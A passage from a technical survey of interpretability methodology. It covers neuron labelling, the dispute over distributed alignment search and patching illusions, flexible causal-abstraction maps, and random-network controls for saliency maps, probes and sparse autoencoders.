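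These estimates come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The second choice has a large effect. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", and treats these as offshoots of a single job. Bolukbasi's annotators, who saw only top sentences, might well have recorded separate patterns. Cammarata's interpretation has some support, since one can watch a neuron acquire its offshoots during training. But if any reasonable link counts, one will find more links the harder one looks. When an automated tool reported unrelated jobs for a neuron concerned with the Titanic, a closer look showed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. That finding may be right, but the closer look resembles the one the politeness researcher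 gave her forum posts and not her emails. An even-handed audit would also re-examine the apparent successes.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more formal tests. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge model could tell text on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This comparison is easy because, as Huang and colleagues pointed out, random text rarely contains the near misses that would show a description to be too broad. In a more demanding test, a model used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That test goes beyond the original corpus, but it still concerns only the top of the neurons' activation range.

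Tigges and colleagues justify their focus on strong activations by arguing that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3 percent of its range. When they disabled the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the parts of the network they studied, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This differs from the finding in ResNet-50, though the networks and measures also differ. Even if Tigges and colleagues' result holds generally, 3 percent of the Quora questions would be nearly 5,000 sentences, so reading ten of them would still be a poor way to learn what the neuron does.

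inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the disabling test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000, which is a lot to read even if every neuron has a clear meaning. inneratom-ai also found a version of the BERT problem in two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons. Neurons in these blocks looked very selective on the tokens they received, but they looked almost as selective on groups of tokens that a standard clustering algorithm had formed. Much of the selectivity came from the sorting of the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the sorting depends much less on the token.

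Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) avoids top-activating examples in another way, by asking what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. It lists the BERT result among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

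This suggests how some apparent changes of meaning could arise. The John neuron would get one label from a corpus of security manuals and another from a corpus of sermons, and neither would capture its meaning. But the result does not show that labels based on firing are stable. A neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, so by construction only the sign and size of its contribution can differ between corpora. The uncertainty is then in how to read that vector, which Shone and Dunlap do with a tool called the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy text positions can corrupt the J-lens's readings, and their improved version filters out spurious words. The 1 percent figure therefore needs a comparison with random vectors read through the same lens, just as BERT's neurons needed one with random directions.

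Besides reading labels, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons chosen for their apparent meaning can therefore be useful, whatever they actually represent.

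The 2021 and 2026 results may both be correct, because they concern different units. The BERT study used entries in the running total to which every layer adds its output, while the 2026 studies used neurons inside a transformer's MLP blocks, each with its own nonlinear function. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack many features into the running total but not into the MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAEs do. If this is right, BERT's output entries could be no more meaningful than random directions even though most MLP neurons have one main role.

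To find out, researchers would need to repeat the 2021 design on MLP neurons, labelling them from one corpus, having blind annotators check the labels on others, and putting random directions through the same process. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. The old objection to the choice of text still applies. testingthewaters (2026) raised it again in November in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asking what texts the results rest on and suggesting tests with gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90 percent figure.

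## Directions found by optimisation

Labels like "song titles" for a BERT neuron rest on correlation, so many researchers put more trust in interventions. A researcher replaces the activation along one direction, and if the model's answer changes exactly as her hypothesis predicts, she treats this as evidence that the model uses that direction. One well-known method finds the direction by a gradient search that maximises the intervention's success, so when she reports that the intervention works, she has already used its success to choose the direction.

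### Distributed alignment search

The method is called distributed alignment search (DAS). It is easiest to explain with indirect object identification, a task that both sides of a later dispute used. Given a prompt that begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small answers "Mary". One hypothesis is that the model records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and then picks the other name.

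In this prompt the repeated name, John, came second, so the model picks the first name. If the prompt had begun "When John and Mary went to the store", John would have come first and the model would have picked the second name. If a researcher could move only the record of position from this other prompt (the source) into the original one (the base), the model should pick the second name in the base prompt and answer "John".

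Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradients to search a chosen layer for a direction where patching changes the model's answer as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. At each step, the researcher runs the model on a base prompt and replaces the activation's value along the direction with its value on a source prompt, leaving everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. The search then adjusts the direction to make the predicted answer more likely. It uses many pairs of prompts, and the model's own weights stay fixed. For a subspace with several dimensions, the researcher learns a rotation of the layer's activations and patches a fixed number of the rotated coordinates.

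She scores the result by trying it on new pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of these interventions after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say that at 100 percent the hypothesis faithfully explains how the model behaves under those interventions. Scores that high are uncommon, but the paper reports about 85 percent for a simple reasoning task in the language model Alpaca.

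### How a patch can work through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can have the predicted effect even when the model does not normally use that direction. Write *a* for the layer's activations on the base prompt, *a′* for its activations on the source prompt, and *v* for a direction of length 1. The value along the direction is *v*·*a*, the weighted sum from the first section. Patching gives

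patched activation = *a* + (*v*·*a′* − *v*·*a*) *v*

This changes the answer only if the value along *v* differs between the two prompts, since otherwise the bracket is zero, and if later parts of the model respond to changes along *v*. A direction that the model uses to carry the information will meet both conditions, but so can a mixture of two directions that each meet only one.

Let *d* be a disconnected direction. Its value differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model responds to it. Let *m* be a dormant direction. Later parts would respond to it, but its value is the same on both prompts. Suppose both have length 1 and are at right angles, and take *v* = (*d* + *m*)/√2. Because *m* has the same value on both prompts, the bracket reduces to (*d*·*a′* − *d*·*a*)/√2, and the patch adds

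½ (*d*·*a′* − *d*·*a*) (*d* + *m*)

The *d* part of this has no effect, but the *m* part does, and its size depends on how much the prompts differ along *d*. Patching either direction alone would do nothing, because nothing responds to *d* and the prompts do not differ along *m*. Makelov and colleagues also prove that an equal mix of *d* and *m* gives the largest push along *m*, so a search for the strongest patch of this kind will tend towards that mix.

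They illustrate this with a network that has one input *x*, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃, which is just *x*. Unit *h*₁ is disconnected, *h*₂ is dormant, and *h*₃ carries the signal. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5):

- Patching *h*₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as one would expect.
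- Patching *h*₁ gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.
- Patching *h*₂ changes nothing, because it is 0 on both inputs.
- Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch along the mixed direction works as well as the patch on *h*₃, although it does not change *h*₃. It succeeds by setting *h*₂ to 2, a value that no input produces.

Transformers have plenty of room for such mixtures. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the running total that later layers take as input. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations, called the block's null space, therefore have no effect on anything later, though activations can still differ between prompts along them. The remaining dimensions are enough to push the running total in any direction. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find a misleading direction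 in almost every MLP block that sits between two components, one of which affects the other through the running total, even if the block contributes nothing to the task. To detect one, they remove the null-space part of *v* and patch along the rest. If the effect mostly disappears, they suspect an illusion.

### Names, landmarks and a success

Earlier work on GPT-2 small found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the running total, and that three heads in layers 9 and 10 do most of the reading. It found no significant contribution from the MLP block in layer 8, which sits between these two groups. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on that block's neurons and another on the running total just after it. They trained on several hundred pairs of prompts and tested the directions on prompts with new names, objects, places and sentence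 templates.

Besides IIA, they measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, in log-odds. At 0 percent the preference is unchanged, at 100 percent it has disappeared on average, and above 100 percent the model prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
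| DAS direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP block removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, yet patching the whole block slightly increased that preference. Most of the direction's effect depended on its null-space part, which can't affect the output by itself. Allowing 100 dimensions instead of one gave a similar result.

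Makelov and colleagues count the direction in the running total as a success. Every part of the running total can affect something later in the model, so for this test they removed the part that the three reading heads do not use, and the effect barely changed. They also used gradients to calculate the direction that most shifts those heads' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones typically score about 0.03. Of the components that write to the running total, only the heads already known to carry the position signal wrote different values along the DAS direction for the two name orders. DAS can therefore find directions that the model uses, and in this case there was separate evidence of which components wrote the signal and which read it.

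To test whether the MLP block mattered, they replaced its weights with random ones of a similar scale and trained a new DAS direction on the resulting activations. When patching, they kept the real block's output and added only the change that the patch caused in the random block's output. This reduced the model's preference even more than patching the original direction had. A random block has learned nothing about names, so its location between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it was enough for the search to find such a direction.

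This problem differs from the chance correlations in random labels, because the direction in the MLP block kept its effect on names and templates that were not used in the search. Overfitting therefore does not explain it, and more data would not remove it. DAS could also overfit. When Makelov and colleagues trained it on prompts with only two names, the directions it found worked much better on those prompts than on others.

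They found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, where they trained directions using 40 pairs of facts. For instance, they tried to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by patching from a prompt about the Colosseum. The patches often worked, but not after the researchers removed the null-space part of the directions. Patching the whole MLP block had a negligible effect.

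This may explain why other researchers found that ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP block's weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention on a single direction, and that this intervention has almost no effect without its null-space part. A successful edit therefore does not show where the model stores a fact.

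### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that the null-space test would also rule out directions that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, both sides agree that *h*₃, the direction (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. But the output depends only on 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, so the direction (0, −1, 2) is also disconnected, because its two contributions cancel. The part of (0, 0, 1) that lies along this direction is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas patching *h*₃ moves it to 5. The accepted direction keeps only 20 percent of its effect, so the test would classify it as an illusion.

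That calculation leaves the remainder at its shortened length of about 0.45, while Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. But here the rescaled patch recovers the whole effect, since patching along (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same remainder after rescaling, so it passes too. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as *h*₃. Neither version of the test can pick out the misleading direction in this network, so the objection holds. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where a block has 768 outputs instead of one. There, the test removed most of the effect in the MLP block and very little in the running total.

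Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that inputs cause activations to vary in many directions, and that nothing forces this variation to avoid the null space. In the small network, *h*₁ rises and falls with *x* although nothing downstream uses it. A faithful representation of *x* can easily overlap with directions like this, and ordinary patching of whole components also changes activations along them. Wu and colleagues therefore agree that the phenomenon will be common, but regard it as a fact about the geometry of representations that a good method should be able to discover.

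One reading of the small network supports them. On input *x*, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes *x* to the output, (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −*x*, and *h*₃ contributes another *x*, so the network computes *x* − *x* + *x*. On this reading, the mixed direction does carry a copy of the input, which another direction normally cancels. The patch changes that copy to 5 and leaves the other terms alone, giving 5 − 1 + 1 = 5.

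Wu and colleagues' last objections concern the experiments. The four patches in the disputed MLP block had IIAs between 0 and 4.2 percent, in a model that solves the task 91.6 percent of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They distrust the log-odds measure because it can show a large effect when no answer changes. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name falls by about half, but its answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar accuracies, 4 percent in the MLP block and 70 percent in the running total. A researcher who followed their advice to rely on IIA would not have concluded that the MLP block carries the position signal.

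Their example is far from the actual experiment, though, in which GPT-2 small favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. A reduction of 46.7 percent would bring that down to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several heads write and read the signal, so a single component could contribute a lot without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues found further support for this when they trained a direction on each attention head in layer 8 separately, and every head had an IIA of about 0 percent. Yet two of those heads were the ones earlier work had found to carry the position signal, and leaving either out of a combined search lowered accuracy more than leaving out any other head. A low IIA for one component is therefore weak evidence that the component carries nothing.

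The complaint about low accuracy does not apply to the facts experiment, since many of its patches did change the answer. Wu and colleagues object to its design instead. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction only had to make the model return the source prompt's answer. Unsurprisingly, a search can find such a direction, and the result provides little evidence about how DAS performs when researchers train it on many examples and test it on others.

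### Where the two sides still differ

Both sides think that the MLP block in layer 8 plays little or no part in the task, and they expect DAS to find directions like the one there in many networks. They disagree about whether such a direction belongs in an explanation of the model. A copy of the signal that something else cancels is part of how the network works if single directions are legitimate units of explanation. If the units are whole components, such as an MLP block, the block does nothing here and the patch created a route that the model does not use.

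Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation, and they show that rotating the coordinates of the small network makes the mixed direction look like the one that carries the signal. For real models, they argue from plausibility. Attention heads and MLP blocks seem to have different functions, so one should not mix their activations freely, and it would be strange if every MLP block along a route contained strong signals that happened to cancel.

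Their experiment with random weights gives firmer support to a narrower claim, that finding a working direction is not evidence that the block learned to carry the signal. A search can find such a direction even in a block that has learned nothing. Wu and colleagues could accept this and still call the direction a real feature of the network's geometry. But most readers of an interpretability paper want to know what training produced, and a successful patch alone doesn't show that.

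### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS searches only flat subspaces, a restriction that causal abstraction, the theory behind it, does not require. Under that theory, an algorithm describes a network if some map connects their internal states so that interventions on one match interventions on the other. DAS uses a rotation as its map, but any reversible transformation would work. The researcher transforms a layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between prompts, and transforms the result back.

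With no limit on the transformation, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
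- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each input produces a unique pattern of activations. A sufficiently complicated map can use that pattern to look up the value the algorithm would have at that step and, after a swap, produce an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

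They therefore tried to learn such maps with reversible neural networks. One task is to decide, given four short lists of numbers, whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. With rotations, IIA for two plausible algorithms fell sharply in the third layer of a small trained network, which suggests that the relevant information becomes harder to find there. With flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the information becomes harder to find. In networks with random weights, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80 percent in the best of five runs.

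Even with flexible maps, IIA stayed near 50 percent for an algorithm that copies the first list and does the rest of the work later. Sutter and colleagues could fit this algorithm to 1,000 training examples with over 99 percent accuracy, but not to the full set of 1.28 million. They suspect their maps were too small to represent the function in the proof.

They also tested a task with names, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm checks the order in which the names repeat and picks one of the two accordingly. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights, even though such models can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the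 network solves the task.

These tests used new sentences but kept the names from training. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, they could no longer find a working map for the random network. The trained network still had perfect IIA with a flexible map and fairly high IIA with a rotation. Testing on new names can therefore reveal that a map has memorised its training material, which testing on new sentences with the old names could not do.

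Even this kind of test may not identify the right algorithm. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three yes-or-no conditions, A, B and C. The task can be solved by computing "A and B, or B and C" or by computing "B, and either A or C", which always give the same answer through different intermediate steps. They trained networks to use one algorithm or the other in their second layer, so they knew which was correct. With rotations, the correct algorithm scored perfectly in that layer, while the wrong one scored about 75 percent in one case and 65 percent in the other. With flexible maps, the wrong algorithm scored almost as well as the correct one, even on newly sampled inputs.

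Restricting the search to rotations avoids this problem, but only by assuming that the network stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store some information non-linearly, which such a search could miss. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

### What a selected intervention can show

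A patch that a researcher chose because it works shows that the relevant difference between prompts is available at that place in the network, and that changing the activations there can produce the predicted answer. Both are often true of places that play no part in the task. Gradient search is good at finding a direction that links the difference to the answer, so its success is weaker evidence that the network uses that place for the task than the success of a patch the researcher specified beforehand. Guo and colleagues' result also implies that ordinary prompts don't determine how the network responds along a dormant direction. A patch that pushes activations along one shows what the network can do in a state it would not otherwise reach.

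Directions found by optimisation need to be tested on new data, which should differ from the training data in whatever the search might have memorised. The random Pythia model failed such a test. But the direction in GPT-2's MLP block kept its effect on new names and templates, so passing the test is not enough to show that a model uses a direction.

A researcher gets more useful evidence by comparing the result with what the same search achieves when her hypothesis is false. She can search for a rival algorithm with the same kind of map, or repeat the search in a component with random weights. If the scores are similar, the original success gives no reason to prefer her hypothesis. She can also look for evidence that the search was not optimising for, such as which components write to the direction during ordinary runs and which ones read it. This kind of evidence supported the direction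 in GPT-2's running total.

As the largest Pythia model learned the names task, IIA with a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most flexible maps scored nearly 100 percent throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this result inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they can't justify the intuition formally. IIA with a rotation was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear search may itself learn part of the task.

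## Random networks and random dictionaries as controls

Researchers can repeat almost any interpretability analysis on random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did with their search in an MLP block. But there are several ways to build a network that has learned nothing, and they can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Saliency maps and probes

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and redrew the maps. With two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, the maps hardly changed, even when every layer was random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a neural network nor training data. The maps had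 seemed convincing because a bird's outline is a plausible basis for classifying an image as a bird.

The maps from plain gradients did change, as they should. For a method called integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure of similarity, so a control can have forking paths too. The bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the absolute values of the new maps still correlated with those of the originals. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

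The result also depends on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object in the trained network and gave a visibly different map in the random one, so it passed. If an image contains only one object, a good map and a meaningless one may both highlight it.

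Language researchers had a similar worry about probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. The politeness researcher's direction is a linear probe. A probe that predicts parts of speech accurately may be using grammatical information in the activations, or it may have memorised which words are nouns. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the random tags its selectivity.

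On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags and 71.2 percent of the random tags right. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The added flexibility barely improved accuracy on the real tags but helped the probe fit the random ones, much as Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps could fit algorithms that the network did not use.

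Hewitt and Liang also tried an untrained network, which received ELMo's learned word vectors and mixed them with random weights. The linear probe's results were:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer are hardly more accurate than probes on random weights, and the flexible probe was slightly less accurate, but the second layer has the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the untrained network preserves the identity of each word, which is a good guide to its part of speech. The second layer has lost some of that information, so a probe that does equally well there must be using something else. Training can make a network discard information that random weights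 would have passed on, which lowers the trained network's score in a comparison of raw accuracy.

Selectivity also has a weakness, because it assumes that the activations contain nothing about the random tags, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations that identify a word also determine its random tag, so a high score on the control doesn't necessarily mean the probe is too powerful.

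A good control removes the shortcut a probe might take, and shortcuts differ between tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a given state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can predict only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they must have detected something besides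 position.

### A significance test with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whose title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. The researcher chooses a measure of success *T*, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. She then builds *B* random networks, repeats the whole analysis on each one, and calculates

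*p* = (1 + number of random networks whose *T* is at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

The extra 1s count the trained network as one of the *B* + 1 networks. If training made no difference to *T*, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank, with a 1/(*B* + 1) chance of coming first. The test is valid for any number of random networks, but *B* limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 networks the smallest possible value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. As with shuffled labels, repeating the whole search on each random network accounts for the search's flexibility.

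Méloux and colleagues applied this to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe on every layer. All layers did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers came closer to doing so. A random network still gives "wonderful" and "terrible" different activations, so the average over a sentence depends on which words it contains, and the probe could learn which words occur in favourable reviews.

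In a test on parts of speech with 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is available from the words themselves and is still present after passing through random layers.

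The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m. Méloux and colleagues randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the network. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in location. After random layers, the figure fell to about 38 percent. The probe did slightly better after trained layers than after random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. The later layers had therefore learned something about geography, but much of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings. If the embeddings had also been randomised, what they had learned would have been wrongly attributed to the layers.

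These tests also involve multiple comparisons, because each one covers every layer. BERT has twelve layers, so the simplest correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. A comparison with 100 random networks cannot produce a p-value that small, so the researcher would need at least 239. She could instead score each network, trained or random, by its best layer, which would leave only one test. The geography result is large enough to remain significant under either correction. The part-of-speech result is less certain, since Méloux and colleagues do not describe a correction across layers.

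### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

Random controls are especially important for SAEs because of what researchers train them to do. Let *x* be a layer's activations on one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, calculates the latents' activations *z*:

*z* = *f*(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

Each row of the matrix *W*ₑ is the direction that one latent looks for, *b*ₑ contains adjustable offsets, and *f* sets most of the results to zero. In the simplest version, *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, gives each latent *j* a direction *d*ⱼ and adds these up to approximate the original activations:

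*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the offsets to reduce

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

averaged over many tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the use of many latents at once. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents on each token, while BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit across a batch of tokens, so that some tokens can use more than others. Researchers usually report the quality of the reconstruction as explained variance, which is 1 when it is perfect and 0 when it is no better than always predicting the average activation.

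The SAE training objective doesn't measure meaning or how the network uses its activations. Researchers hope that the shortest accurate description of the activations will use the network's own features. But SAE training searches for a short description of any set of vectors, including the activations of a network that has learned nothing.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions and one further control:

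- They replaced all the weights, including the embeddings, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals.
- They did the same but kept the trained embeddings and the matrix that converts the final activations into predictions.
- They used each model's actual starting weights, from before its first training step.
- As a control that should fail, they kept the trained model but gave it a fresh random vector for every token, so that even the same word never looked the same twice.

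They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model write explanations from texts that activated them. To score an explanation, they showed the language model passages with some tokens marked and asked it to judge, using the explanation, whether the marked tokens activated the latent. In the largest model studied, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. On reconstruction measures, the random networks also tended to be closer to the trained ones than to the noise control. The pattern held when they changed the size and sparsity of the dictionary, and in tests on two of the models with ten times as much training data.

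This may be because the model that wrote the explanations turned single words into concepts. The explanation for one latent, from a 6.9-billion-parameter model with random layers, began "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished", but in its top examples the latent was active only on the word "tasks", in passages about cryptocurrency rewards and about mitochondria. A latent from another random version fired on "Stark" in the names of a Mississippi town, a lighting company and Iron Man, but its explanation concerned people with authority over something.

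Single-word latents are easy to score well on, and larger dictionaries have more room for them. Heap and colleagues used 64 latents for every dimension of the layer, which gives 32,768 latents in the smallest Pythia model and 262,144 in the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the largest SAEs could have had a latent for every token with most of the dictionary left over. This may partly explain why scores for random networks were relatively low in small models and closer to those of trained networks in large ones. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that latents become more specific as the dictionary grows.

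They did find a measure that separated the trained networks. For each latent, they calculated what share *s* of its total activation in the top examples fell on each distinct token, and then the entropy of those shares:

entropy = −(*s*₁ log *s*₁ + *s*₂ log *s*₂ + …)

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The average entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

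High entropy alone doesn't mean that a latent is abstract. The noise control's latents had consistently high entropy, but they fired on many unrelated tokens and their explanations failed. In the random networks, explanations also tended to get worse as entropy rose. Only the trained networks produced latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. This is good evidence that SAEs find something in trained language models that they do not find in random ones, though an average score doesn't show this difference. The entropies come from top-activating examples, however, so they leave out weaker activations, as do labels based on a neuron's strongest activations.

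### One-layer transformers, chess and raw dimensions

Other researchers have found much larger differences between trained and random networks. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer and found that automated scores clearly separated it from a random version. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with the larger gaps they saw in small models.

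In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. Properties of the board, such as whether a knight is on f3, can be calculated from the moves. Their coverage measure finds the latent that best detects each property, then averages the scores of these best latents. Picking the best latent inflates the score, as in any large search, but it does the same for an SAE trained on a random network. Another measure, board reconstruction, uses 1,000 games to choose reliable latents and 1,000 others to test whether those latents can recover the board. SAEs were considerably better at recovering the board from trained chess models than from random ones.

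Heap and colleagues point out that language may be unusually easy for a random network. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a specific meaning, so a latent that detects a rare token will often seem to detect a concept. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare and has no token of its own. The chess model's input also doesn't include the board. The move "Nf3" shows that a knight has reached f3, but determining whether it is still there ten moves later requires tracking the game. Méloux and colleagues recommend this kind of task as a contrast to their own, because the answer can't be read directly from the tokens.

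A more recent study, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), found a difference between trained and random versions of ordinary language models. It looked for features in a model's raw dimensions without training an SAE. With random weights, none of 175 features reached the cut-off of 0.75 in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in Mistral 7B. A search of the random networks without predefined features made 200 attempts per model and found just one candidate, in Mistral, which responded to "widely", "itched", "EqualTo" and other unrelated tokens. The cut-off exaggerates the contrast, because average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for random networks and 0.76 to 0.84 for trained ones. The study also used only one random version of each model. Still, it required features to have a coherent meaning, so a latent that fires only on "Stark" would probably not have qualified.

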